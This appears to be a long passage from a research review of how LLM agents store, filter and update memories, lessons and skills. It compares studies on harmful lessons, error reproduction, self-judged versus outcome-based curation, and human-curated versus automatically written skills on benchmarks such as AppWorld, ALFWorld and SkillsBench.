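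With ACE, the method never left an agent more than 0.8 points below its baseline. But Gemma scored 63.5 on AppWorld when the method was used with Dynamic Cheatsheet, compared with 70.6 with no playbook. Pham and colleagues attribute most of this drop to AppWorld's practice tasks, which came from a different part of the benchmark than the evaluation tasks. The method's mathematical guarantee is also loose. With seven candidates and 171 episodes for each, as on AppWorld, the chosen candidate could still be about 25 points worse than the best one, even on tasks just like the practice tasks.

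The method needs practice tasks with known outcomes and enough computation to attempt them many times. On AppWorld, writing, testing and comparing three playbooks took about 4,600 episodes. For ACE, the method used about five times as many tokens before deployment as writing a single playbook, but the resulting playbooks were shorter and saved tokens on every later task.

Pham and colleagues tried to do without known outcomes. They still included blocks at random but had the model judge whether each attempt had reached its goal. The resulting playbooks failed for both Qwen models on AppWorld with pass or fail feedback, whatever prompt the judge received and even when another model was the judge. Random inclusion made the comparison fair, but the judgments of success were unreliable. ACE's tags were based on known task results but lacked a fair comparison, because the reflector was never given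 attempts at the same tasks without the lesson.

### Weighing a lesson for the task at hand

Randomized Block Curation gives each block one value for all tasks, although a lesson can help with one task and mislead on another. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how useful a stored lesson will be for the agent's current task. The estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, represent the evidence for and against the lesson, and both equal 1 when there is no evidence.

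For example, if a lesson has helped in its only trial, α = 2 and β = 1, so the average of the curve is 0.67 and its standard deviation is 0.24. For a lesson that has helped in 97 of 100 trials, the average is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.02. A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher, at 100% against 97%.

Most pairs of task and lesson occur only once, so instead of keeping such a tally for each pair, the system uses a small trained model that reads the task and the lesson and predicts α and β. The program then draws a random number from each lesson's curve, combines it with how closely the lesson resembles the task, and gives the agent up to three lessons. Because the draw is random, the agent sometimes tries uncertain lessons.

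After the agent answers, the system runs the task again with each lesson left out in turn:

*A*ᵢ = *R* − *R*₋ᵢ

*R* is 1 if the agent succeeds with all the lessons and 0 if it fails, and *R*₋ᵢ is the same score without lesson *i*. If the agent fails with lesson *i* and succeeds without it, *A*ᵢ is −1, which is evidence that the lesson did harm. These results are used to train the small model for later tasks.

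The scores come from an answer key for questions and from running the code for programming problems. So this method, too, needs an outcome signal after every task it learns from. A single rerun is also a noisy test. If the agent gets a question right 60% of the time regardless of its notes, two independent runs will score differently 48% of the time, so a useless lesson will often look helpful or harmful. The small model has to average out this noise over many tasks.

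On five benchmarks, the memory raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 48.2 to 53.4 and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 to 54.6. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the system makes three attempts at each question and a judge picks one. Xu and colleagues gave three other memory systems the same number of attempts on two of the benchmarks, and their own system still scored higher, but they don't describe running the same test with an empty memory. When they replaced the value estimates with similarity alone, scores fell on all three benchmarks they tested.

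### Testing a lesson before storing it

In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the system tests each lesson before keeping it in memory. The model has to write down when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently and what result to expect. The system adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three groups of tasks.

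For the warehouse lesson "add one hour to the customer's time", the first group would contain more Lisbon deliveries, where the lesson should help. The second would contain cases designed to break it, such as the Helsinki delivery, and the third would contain bookings that the agent already gets right. The lesson enters the memory only if it helps enough on the first group and does little harm on the other two. If it helps but applies too broadly, the system may narrow its condition once and test it again. "Add one hour for customers in Lisbon" might then pass.

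In an exploratory study, Tang and colleagues found that broad, vaguely worded lessons did more harm than specific ones, on tasks that only looked similar and on tasks the agent had already solved. With their filter, 3.6% of the lessons that entered the memory were harmful. The filter requires test tasks whose results a program or another outside check can score, and it must be given counterexamples.

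### Training a model to check its notes

Bad lessons would matter less if the model checked them before relying on them. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability by giving three models step-by-step plans for tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and tool use. Good plans raised the score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Misleading plans lowered it in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. A separate model wrote the misleading plans to look plausible, so they were probably harder to resist than most mistakes in a model's own notes.

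They then trained two small open-weight models to be more selective. In the first stage, each model was given a problem with a misleading plan and learned to produce a solution known to be correct. In the second, it received a reward for succeeding despite a misleading plan. On a mathematics competition, bad plans lowered the untrained model's score by 20.0 points, but only by 6.7 after the first stage. Good plans, however, had raised the score by 13.3 points before training and now lowered it by 3.3, so the model had come to rely less on plans in general. After the second stage, good plans raised the score by 6.7 points and bad ones lowered it by 16.7.

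In a further test that used memory, the model had to answer questions about past records. It could search the original archive, and it had either reliable notes, corrupted notes or no notes. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Correct, no notes | Correct, reliable notes | Correct, corrupted notes | Searched archive, reliable notes | Searched archive, corrupted notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
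| None | 21.1 | 95.6 | 10.0 | 72.2 | 65.6 |
| First stage | 28.9 | 92.2 | 14.4 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Both stages | 25.6 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 74.4 |

Before training, the model searched the archive less often when its notes were corrupted. After both stages of training, it searched more often in that case, as it should. But training did not reduce the damage from corrupted notes, which lowered the untrained model's score by 11.1 points and the fully trained model's by 12.3. Wang and colleagues describe the change in searching as greater robustness to corrupted memory. Scores with corrupted notes did rise slightly after training, but scores without notes rose too.

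This approach needs verified solutions and rewards during training, before the model is frozen, but no outcome signal afterwards.

### Weighing lessons without an outside signal

*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) uses agreement among the model's own answers in place of an answer key. Its memory stores short instructions for single steps of reasoning, each with a description of the goal it serves. The model first answers a question several times. If the answers agree, the system treats the common answer as correct and explores many solutions using different stored instructions. From the results, a small classifier for each instruction learns to predict when using that instruction will lead to the common answer. If the first answers disagree, the system uses the classifiers to choose instructions that may help.

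With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 66.4%, from 59.3% for the same procedure without memory. Choosing instructions by their goals alone gave 62.7%. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 53.3% without memory and 55.3% when choosing by goals alone. The classifiers added about 4 to 5 points over choosing by goals alone, without an answer key. The method can also start from labeled questions, but these runs didn't use that option.

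The agreed answers were right for 17 of 18 questions on the first exam and 13 of 17 on the second. Tong and Gong removed the second exam's four wrong answers before training the classifiers, and accuracy on AIME 2025 hardly changed (60.0% against 60.3%). A wrong final answer can follow many correct steps, and human raters found the steps from questions with wrong agreed answers only somewhat less correct than the others.

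These results show that a model can sometimes choose better among its own notes without outside help. They do not show that it can identify a harmful note, because an instruction that leads every attempt to the same wrong answer still gets full credit.

Many agent tasks have no single answer for samples to agree on. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write its own criteria for judging such tasks, based on public policies and descriptions of its tools. The criteria then stayed fixed. After each attempt, copies of the model applied them to the record of the attempt and the resulting state of the database. If the attempt failed, the agent could try again. The memory counted how often each lesson preceded a success or a failure and could remove lessons with poor track records.

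Without using any labels, the system raised the agent's completion rate on a mix of customer-service and AppWorld tasks from 81.7% to 89.5%. Most of the gain came from the second attempt. Removing it lowered the score in all five repetitions, by 7.8 points on average. Removing the memory lowered the score by 6.4 points on average but raised it in two of the five repetitions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the memory helped.

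The counts are also a doubtful measure of individual lessons, because every lesson present in an attempt gets credit or blame for the result, with no comparison to an attempt without that lesson. The verdicts were often wrong too. In a separate run on airline customer service, the criteria passed only 6% of tasks when the agent had completed about 66%. With criteria that strict, even a good lesson would have mostly failures counted against it.

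Pham and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model can find harmful lessons on its own. They gave playbooks written by ACE to Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator, which read practice episodes, judged their success without the true outcomes, and chose which lessons to keep. For Qwen 9B on WebShop, the curator raised one playbook's score from 24.3 to 51.9, compared with 43.8 for an empty memory and 45.9 for Randomized Block Curation on the same playbook. When the curator was given the true outcomes, the score rose only to 30.2.

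For Qwen 27B on AppWorld with pass or fail feedback, the same kind of curator started from a playbook that scored 31.2 and produced one that scored 27.8. The model scored 78.4 with no playbook. Self-judgement had removed the harm in the other case but not in this one, and only the benchmarks' own scores showed the difference.

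## Whether stored errors fade or multiply over many updates

Pham and colleagues measured finished playbooks, but a memory in use keeps changing, and each update builds on earlier ones. Errors can enter the memory in two ways. A judge can accept a wrong attempt, which is then stored as an episode. The model can also introduce errors into correct material when it turns episodes into lessons or merges old lessons into new ones. A filter that checks whether attempts were correct can prevent the first kind of error but not the second, because a wrong lesson can come from attempts that were all correct.

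### Agents copy the episodes they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied memories that contain only episodes, so no rewriting was involved. They ran three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in a record of network traffic. Each agent began with 100 or 180 example episodes and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four similar episodes for each.

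The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. For EHRAgent, whose outputs are programs, a plagiarism detector measured this resemblance. Xiong and colleagues call this imitation experience-following, and they saw it in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 too. As a store grows, the best match for each new task tends to get closer and the imitation stronger, which makes correct episodes more useful and wrong ones more damaging.

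They compared four rules for what enters the memory. The figures are percentages of tasks completed correctly.

| What enters the memory | Who judged | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the starting examples | Nobody | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every episode | Nobody | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Loose selection | A language model without the answers | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
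| Strict selection | A program with the correct answers | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues call the strict rule "human evaluation", but it was fully automated. A program compared each answer with the correct one or checked that the planned path stayed close enough to the recorded one. EHRAgent's loose judge was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task.

That signal was a poor filter. It let in 1,781 new episodes, but the agent answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly, so at least 1,000 of the new episodes must have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly twice as high as with the fixed memory, possibly because a program that gives a wrong answer can still show how to search the right tables. A wrong planned path is less useful, and AgentDriver did worse with loose selection than with its starting examples alone.

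Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of stored errors by comparing AgentDriver with a control. Under each rule, the control retrieved the same episodes but with the correct path in place of the stored one, so any difference in success came from errors in the stored paths. A gap appeared at once under all the rules that added episodes. It widened over time when the agent stored everything and when a language model did the selecting. It narrowed under strict selection, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent using its own imperfect paths slightly overtook the control. In this system, whether errors multiplied or faded depended on the quality of the judge.

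Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting episodes. The first removes those that the agent has rarely retrieved in recent tasks. It shrank the stores by 60 to 85% and changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every case. The second removes episodes that the agent has retrieved at least five times if the tasks that used them scored badly on average. The same judge that admitted the episodes supplies these scores.

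| Judge | Deletion | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with the answers | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Program with the answers | By track record | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Language model | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model | By track record | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

Deletion helped all three agents when the verdicts were correct, but it lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score by 7.6 points when a language model gave the verdicts, because the model sometimes marked good episodes as bad. A bad judge therefore does harm both when it chooses which episodes to store and when it chooses which to delete.

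The strict judge had already approved the new episodes that this rule later deleted, so they were correct, but they were poor guides. The tasks they matched looked similar but called for something different, a problem that Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. The problem could be detected from an episode's results on later tasks, but not from its correctness.

### Correct solutions that produce a faulty memory

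In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built ACE, designed an experiment that ruled out wrong verdicts as a cause. In each puzzle, the model sees pairs of colored input and output grids and writes a program that turns each input into its output. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven actions, such as recoloring them or hollowing them out. Because a program generates the puzzles, the researchers could give the model a correct solution to each one and see which kinds of puzzle it merged when it wrote its lessons.

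GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles with no memory. It then received the correct solutions to the same 19 and updated its lessons after each one. After ten passes, it solved 52.6% of them. The abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate. The main text gives 54% as the accuracy, and the plotted accuracy is 52.6%, so the model failed on 46 or 47%. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in one update, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory.

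Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved exaggerates the fall, because the model solved some of them by luck. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy per run | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
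| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% does not depend on how the puzzles were chosen. The first pass hardly changed average accuracy, but it left the model unable to solve 11 puzzles, which means that the model solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The first lessons had made it more reliable on some of those 22. Later passes undid much of that gain, and the model still could not solve the 11.

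### One lesson for six kinds of puzzle

After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, the memory in one run contained a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. This method is sound for some of the puzzles, but it also illustrates all three faults that Zhang and colleagues identify.

The first is misgrouping, in which the model pools experiences that do not belong together. The 19 puzzles used six selection rules, but the lesson preserves only one. The model could tell the rules apart, since it eventually collected examples of all six when it was free to manage its own memory, though this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons at every step, it often merged puzzles with different rules.

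Interference comes next. A lesson loses the conditions under which it applies and misleads the model on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle in which the correct program erases every object of one color. Without memory, the model wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the lesson in its context, it mistook an object of that color for a frame, erased everything outside it, and failed all ten.

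The lesson also overfits, meaning that it includes a detail of the examples as part of the rule. Some puzzles require hollowing out the objects inside a frame, but others require recoloring them, moving them or leaving them alone. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles with only one selection rule. The model kept solving exact repeats but did badly on simple variations.

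A lesson can lose important details through repeated rewriting, even when the model sees only one puzzle. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while studying a puzzle about recoloring the largest object. The first version gave "max size" as an example of what to measure, but the fiftieth referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which no longer identifies the property that matters. Even rare losses become likely over many updates. Ten passes over 19 puzzles make 190 updates, and if each had a 99% chance of preserving a necessary detail, that detail would survive all of them only about 15% of the time.

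A correctness filter could not have protected these memories, because it would have approved every solution that went into them.

### Which part of an update does the damage

To find the harmful step, Zhang and colleagues varied the information and actions available to GPT-5.4 when it updated its lessons, but kept the puzzles and their order the same.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
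|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0 |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keeps the episodes and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging step, but their figures suggest that letting the model see old lessons while it writes new ones does at least as much harm. Banning rewriting and deletion while keeping the old lessons in view gained 6.8 points, and hiding those lessons gained another 20. The model apparently interprets new episodes in light of its earlier conclusions, so a mistake in one lesson can spread to the next without any editing. The best set of lessons still scored 6.6 points below the plain episodes, which reflects what the model lost when it first summarized those episodes.

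Another experiment varied how much control the model had over its memory. In the forced version, it had to turn new episodes into lessons at every step and could not keep the episodes. In the free version, it could keep episodes, delete entries or write lessons. It filled its store with episodes, wrote few lessons, and was about twice as accurate as in the forced version. In a third version, where it could only keep or delete episodes, it did at least as well as in the free one. When Zhang and colleagues let the solver read only the lessons from the free version, its accuracy dropped to the no-memory baseline.

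Stored episodes may work unusually well for these puzzles, since a stored program can often be reused with small changes. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on agent benchmarks. The next table compares summaries of individual episodes with three systems that write lessons or routines (ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet). The ALFWorld episodes were another model's runs that the game had confirmed as successful. In the AppWorld set, 86 of 140 attempts had succeeded.

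| Benchmark and model | No memory | All episode summaries | ACE with answers | ACE without answers | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 57 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
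| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

The episode summaries clearly led on ALFWorld but had mixed results on AppWorld, where ACE did best for two of the three models. Because a model had already condensed each episode, the comparison is better evidence about merging experience from many episodes than about summarizing itself. ACE also scored well above the empty memory in several rows, so lessons from correct material do not always fail.

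Context length does not explain the decline, since padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The decline also occurred with newer agents, when Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own memories through a coding agent, with as much reasoning as each model allowed.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
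| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 8 points of its gain, GLM 5.2 kept none, and the other two finished 10 points below where they had started. Stopping the updates at the peak would have preserved the improvement, but a system would need some measure of success to detect the peak.

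### How a deleted lesson comes back

A model can also learn a false rule from attempts marked as failures. In a run of 200 puzzles, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed programs, all correctly marked, along with the wrong output each had produced. They expected this to help it discard bad lessons. At the end of the run, two of its five lessons described shifting parts of letter-like shapes, a rule that none of the puzzles used. The researchers traced the rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs, which the model had mistaken for a pattern in the puzzles.

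Wang and colleagues study what happens when a bad lesson helps create the episodes that the model learns from next. In the warehouse example, the model could derive the deleted "add one hour" rule again from the remaining episodes. Two accepted bookings, Lisbon and Helsinki, would then support the rule. But the Helsinki booking is not independent evidence, since the agent added the hour there only because it was following the rule.

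They divide this error reproduction into three steps. Let *q* be the chance that the model writes a lesson from material that includes an episode recorded while a bad lesson was in the context. Let α be the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and η the chance that the filter lets it into the store. The chance that one round of writing stores a bad lesson in this way is

*q* × α × η

If *q* is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9, the result is 18%. Deleting the original lesson keeps it out of new episodes but leaves the old ones, so *q* falls only as the store fills with other material. Removing the affected episodes lowers *q* directly. A better judge lowers η, but η stays high if the judge makes the same mistake that produced the lesson. The formula covers only one round, so it does not show that errors must grow over time.

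Wang and colleagues traced which stored lessons were in the agent's context during each episode, and which new lessons came from those episodes. They flagged a lesson as bad if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than other lessons. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

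This fits the theory but is weak support for it. A lesson about a difficult kind of task would be flagged even if it were good, and so would the lessons derived from it, because the agent would use them on the same difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also report no group sizes for these rates and did not check the totals against the detailed logs. Nobody has yet planted a false lesson and measured how often it returns after deletion.

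### Using a lesson once and throwing it away

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores episodes and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five relevant episodes and uses them in one of four ways. It can read them as they are, extract useful actions from successes, form a broader strategy from successes, or write warnings from failures. After the task, the system discards any guidance the model wrote and adds only the new episode to memory.

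A small program chooses among the four modes by looking up the ten most similar past attempts. It scores each mode as

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *n* / *n*ₘ)

where *n* is the number of attempts it looked up and *n*ₘ the number that used this mode. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra call to the model, and attempts that are recent or closely similar count for more. The second term favors modes with few trials. With two trials out of ten it adds 0.54, and with four it adds 0.38. The benchmarks supply the successes and failures, so Anti-Persistence relies on an outcome signal throughout.

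Wang and colleagues tested it with three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. Each agent practised on 500 tasks over ten rounds. They then froze its memory and tested it on tasks it had not seen. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and environment.

| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
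|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 |
| Lessons | 49.0 |
| Lessons and episodes | 49.3 |
| Episodes | 53.5 |
| Episodes, with temporary guidance | 59.9 |

Every memory performed better than no memory, so errors had not outweighed the benefit of the stored lessons after ten rounds. But adding lessons to a store of episodes lowered the average by about 4 points. Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. It also made the fewest calls to the model on average, partly because it sometimes used episodes directly and some tasks took fewer steps.

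A more direct test varied only whether the method stored the guidance after the task.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Storing the guidance eliminated the benefit of having a memory for Llama. Qwen, which also outperformed Llama without memory, lost much less. The results show that the stored guidance did harm, but not how. The models may have reproduced errors in the guidance. Guidance written for one task may also fit the next task less well, which would make it less useful to retrieve even if it were entirely accurate.

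Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen on WebShop with a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, checking each new lesson before it entered the store. This filtering raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. The agent did better, at 56.0%, under Anti-Persistence, which used its episodes but no stored lessons. When the researchers permanently added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, success fell to 44.0%. These figures include no measure of chance variation, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

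Pruning by results was no more successful. AutoRefine, a system that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison, removes the worst-performing fifth of its established lessons after every second round. It averaged 46.7% over the same nine combinations, compared with 49.0% for the plain store of lessons. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the pruning may not have caused the lower score.

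A drawback of Anti-Persistence is that the agent has to work out good advice again each time. In a small AppWorld test, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen lessons that GPT-5.5 had written in matched pairs, one with a correct procedure and one with an incorrect one. Qwen's success rate was 23% with no lessons, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. Given the large gain from correct lessons, discarding all lessons makes sense mainly when a system can't reliably identify the correct ones. Errors can also return after the lessons are discarded, because the agent keeps its past episodes, including any mistakes that temporary guidance led it to make.

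### Training a model to write lessons that last

The models in these studies were prompted to write lessons. In *UMEM*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate small model to write them. It reads each attempt by the main agent, writes a lesson, and either adds it to memory or replaces an old one with it. The main agent's weights stay fixed.

The training targets the overfitting that a check of correctness misses. For each of about 2,000 exam questions, the system finds the three most similar questions. The small model proposes eight possible changes to the memory, and the system tries each change on those three neighbors and not on the original question. The reward for one neighbor is

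*c*₁ − *c*₀ + *c*₁*c*₀(1 − *l*₁/*l*₀)

Here *c*₁ is 1 if the agent's answer with the change matches an answer key and 0 if not, and *c*₀ is the same without the change. The lengths of the two answers are *l*₁ and *l*₀. Suppose a lesson corrects one wrong answer, shortens an already correct answer by 20%, and leaves a third answer wrong. The rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.4. A lesson that only records the answer to the question it came from would get a reward of about zero.

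With GPT-5.1 as the agent, success on ALFWorld was 61.9% without memory, 70.9% when an untrained 4-billion-parameter model managed the memory, and 82.8% when the same model did so after this training. Under the same three conditions, the average over all the benchmarks was 45.4, 53.2 and 57.7. With the weaker Qwen3-8B as the agent, the averages were 47.3, 47.0 and 50.9, so only the trained manager improved the average.

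Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the training. Without training in how to write lessons, GPT-5.1's scores fell by 4.7 points on average. Without training in when to add or replace them, they fell by only 0.7 points. When the reward left out the neighboring questions, the model's score on AIME problems dropped from 51.7 to 41.7, or six questions out of 60. How well the lessons were written mattered more than how the store was managed, which agrees with the losses Zhang and colleagues found in the first summary of an episode.

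Ye and colleagues' results are more mixed than their abstract, which claims that performance grows steadily as the memory evolves. In a single pass through the questions, they describe a "slower and more controlled degradation" than in two rival systems, ReMem and Memp. In a longer test, GPT-5.1 went through ALFWorld ten times with a memory that carried over from each pass to the next. Its success rate fluctuated but recovered after each fall and stayed above those of the rivals in every pass, and its average over all the passes so far rose. Unlike the memories that collapsed after ten passes over 19 puzzles, this one remained useful even though its manager could replace old lessons, so frequent updates do not necessarily ruin a memory.

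UMEM depends on outside information even after training, because the memory manager's prompts during tests still state whether each attempt was correct. Ye and colleagues did not report how long the memory stays stable when the manager has to judge the attempts itself.

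## Whether human curation does better than automated curation

A person curating a memory can add knowledge that neither the model nor its tests contain, and can reject a lesson for reasons that no score reflects. But people are slow and expensive. The term "human curation" can also mean writing lessons, checking them or measuring their effects, and Xiong and colleagues used the label "human evaluation" for strict selection by a program.

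Much of the direct evidence concerns skills, which are folders of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The agent reads a short description of each skill and opens the ones that seem useful, so a collection of skills works as a playbook.

### Skills written before the attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task comes with human-curated skills and a program that tests the result. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed with no skills, with skills the model wrote for itself, and with the curated skills.

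| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated ones raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. In an earlier version of the study, self-written skills also lowered scores, but by only 1.3 points on average.

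This experiment mainly tests whether it matters who writes the skills. In one session, the model read the task, looked through the task's files, and wrote skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. The model had no episodes or verdicts to draw on when it wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model filters its own experience.

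Bad advice also explains only part of the loss. In 10 of 12 attempts that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned its self-written skills. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up the attempt writing skills and never began the task itself. Where agents did use their skills, some errors were serious. One skill, for finding the mass of a scanned object, included an instruction to treat the coordinates as millimetres and convert them, which made the answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task included a warning against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so this example is not clear-cut.

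Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the curated skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most when a task depended on specialist procedures, adding 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. On a task about hedge funds' regulatory filings, no agent succeeded without skills, but 68.5% of attempts passed with a skill that explained where to find the filings and how to read them.

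These gains probably overstate what curation would achieve on ordinary tasks, because the reviewers rejected submissions in which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. Even so, the curated skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. On several of these tasks, the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked.

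### Automated curation with access to the answers

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that their automatically written skills did better than human-curated ones. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 45.5% of attempts with no skills, 42.9% with skills it had written in advance, 56.4% with the human-curated skills and 60.7% with skills from Skill∞.

Skill∞ uses the same model as both agent and optimizer, so the improvement did not come from a stronger teacher. The optimizer has the agent practise with a skill, reads the record to find what went wrong, and writes one or two revised versions. It scores these on a separate set of tasks, and a fresh copy of the model reviews each one. The optimizer then chooses which version to develop further, creating at most four revisions per skill. Its instructions are also a skill, which the system had already improved by the same procedure.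 Without that earlier improvement, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with the human-curated skills.

The optimizer had extensive outside supervision. It received the test program's scores and could read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions. In one case, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. All 60 individual parts passed, but a file that merged several parts failed. The optimizer read the code that had generated the correct answer and found that the code placed each part according to its position in the whole scene. The optimizer added that rule to the skill, along with a script that applies it, and the revised skill passed all five test attempts.

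The human authors worked under stricter rules. SkillsBench rejects skills that contain task-specific file names, numbers or expected outputs, and the contributors drew on public material or their own experience. The comparison therefore shows that a model with tests and reference solutions can produce more useful skills than people who write general guidance, but not that a model can do without outside information about correctness. Skill∞ also optimized a separate skill for each benchmark task, so how well its skills would work on new tasks depends on how closely those tasks resemble its practice tasks.

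The human-curated skills beat Skill∞ by 17.2 points in cybersecurity, 11.1 in finance and 10.0 in natural science. Skill∞ had its largest lead in mathematics, at 92.0% against 40.0%, but that field had only five tasks. Without them, its overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about 1.2. Skill∞ also led overall with a different model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with different agent software (56.9% against 53.3%).

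In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested automated writing without such feedback. Five methods, each run with six models, wrote skills from code repositories and long documents without seeing the tests. One other model then used the skills, attempting each task three times. Without skills, it solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document tasks, so the skills made little difference overall.

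Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks that a model could solve with a reference skill, which they refined using test results. They did not test human-written skills, but their results and those of Skill∞ together suggest that access to test results matters at least as much as whether a person or a model writes the skill.

### Finding the right skill among thousands

An agent must find and open a well-curated skill to benefit from it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made this progressively harder on 84 SkillsBench tasks, using a collection of about 34,000 public skills. The table gives pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6.

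| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to open all of them | 55.4 |
| Curated skills, with the agent deciding which to open | 51.2 |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 |
| The agent searches the whole collection, including the curated skills | 40.1 |
| The agent searches the collection without the curated skills | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

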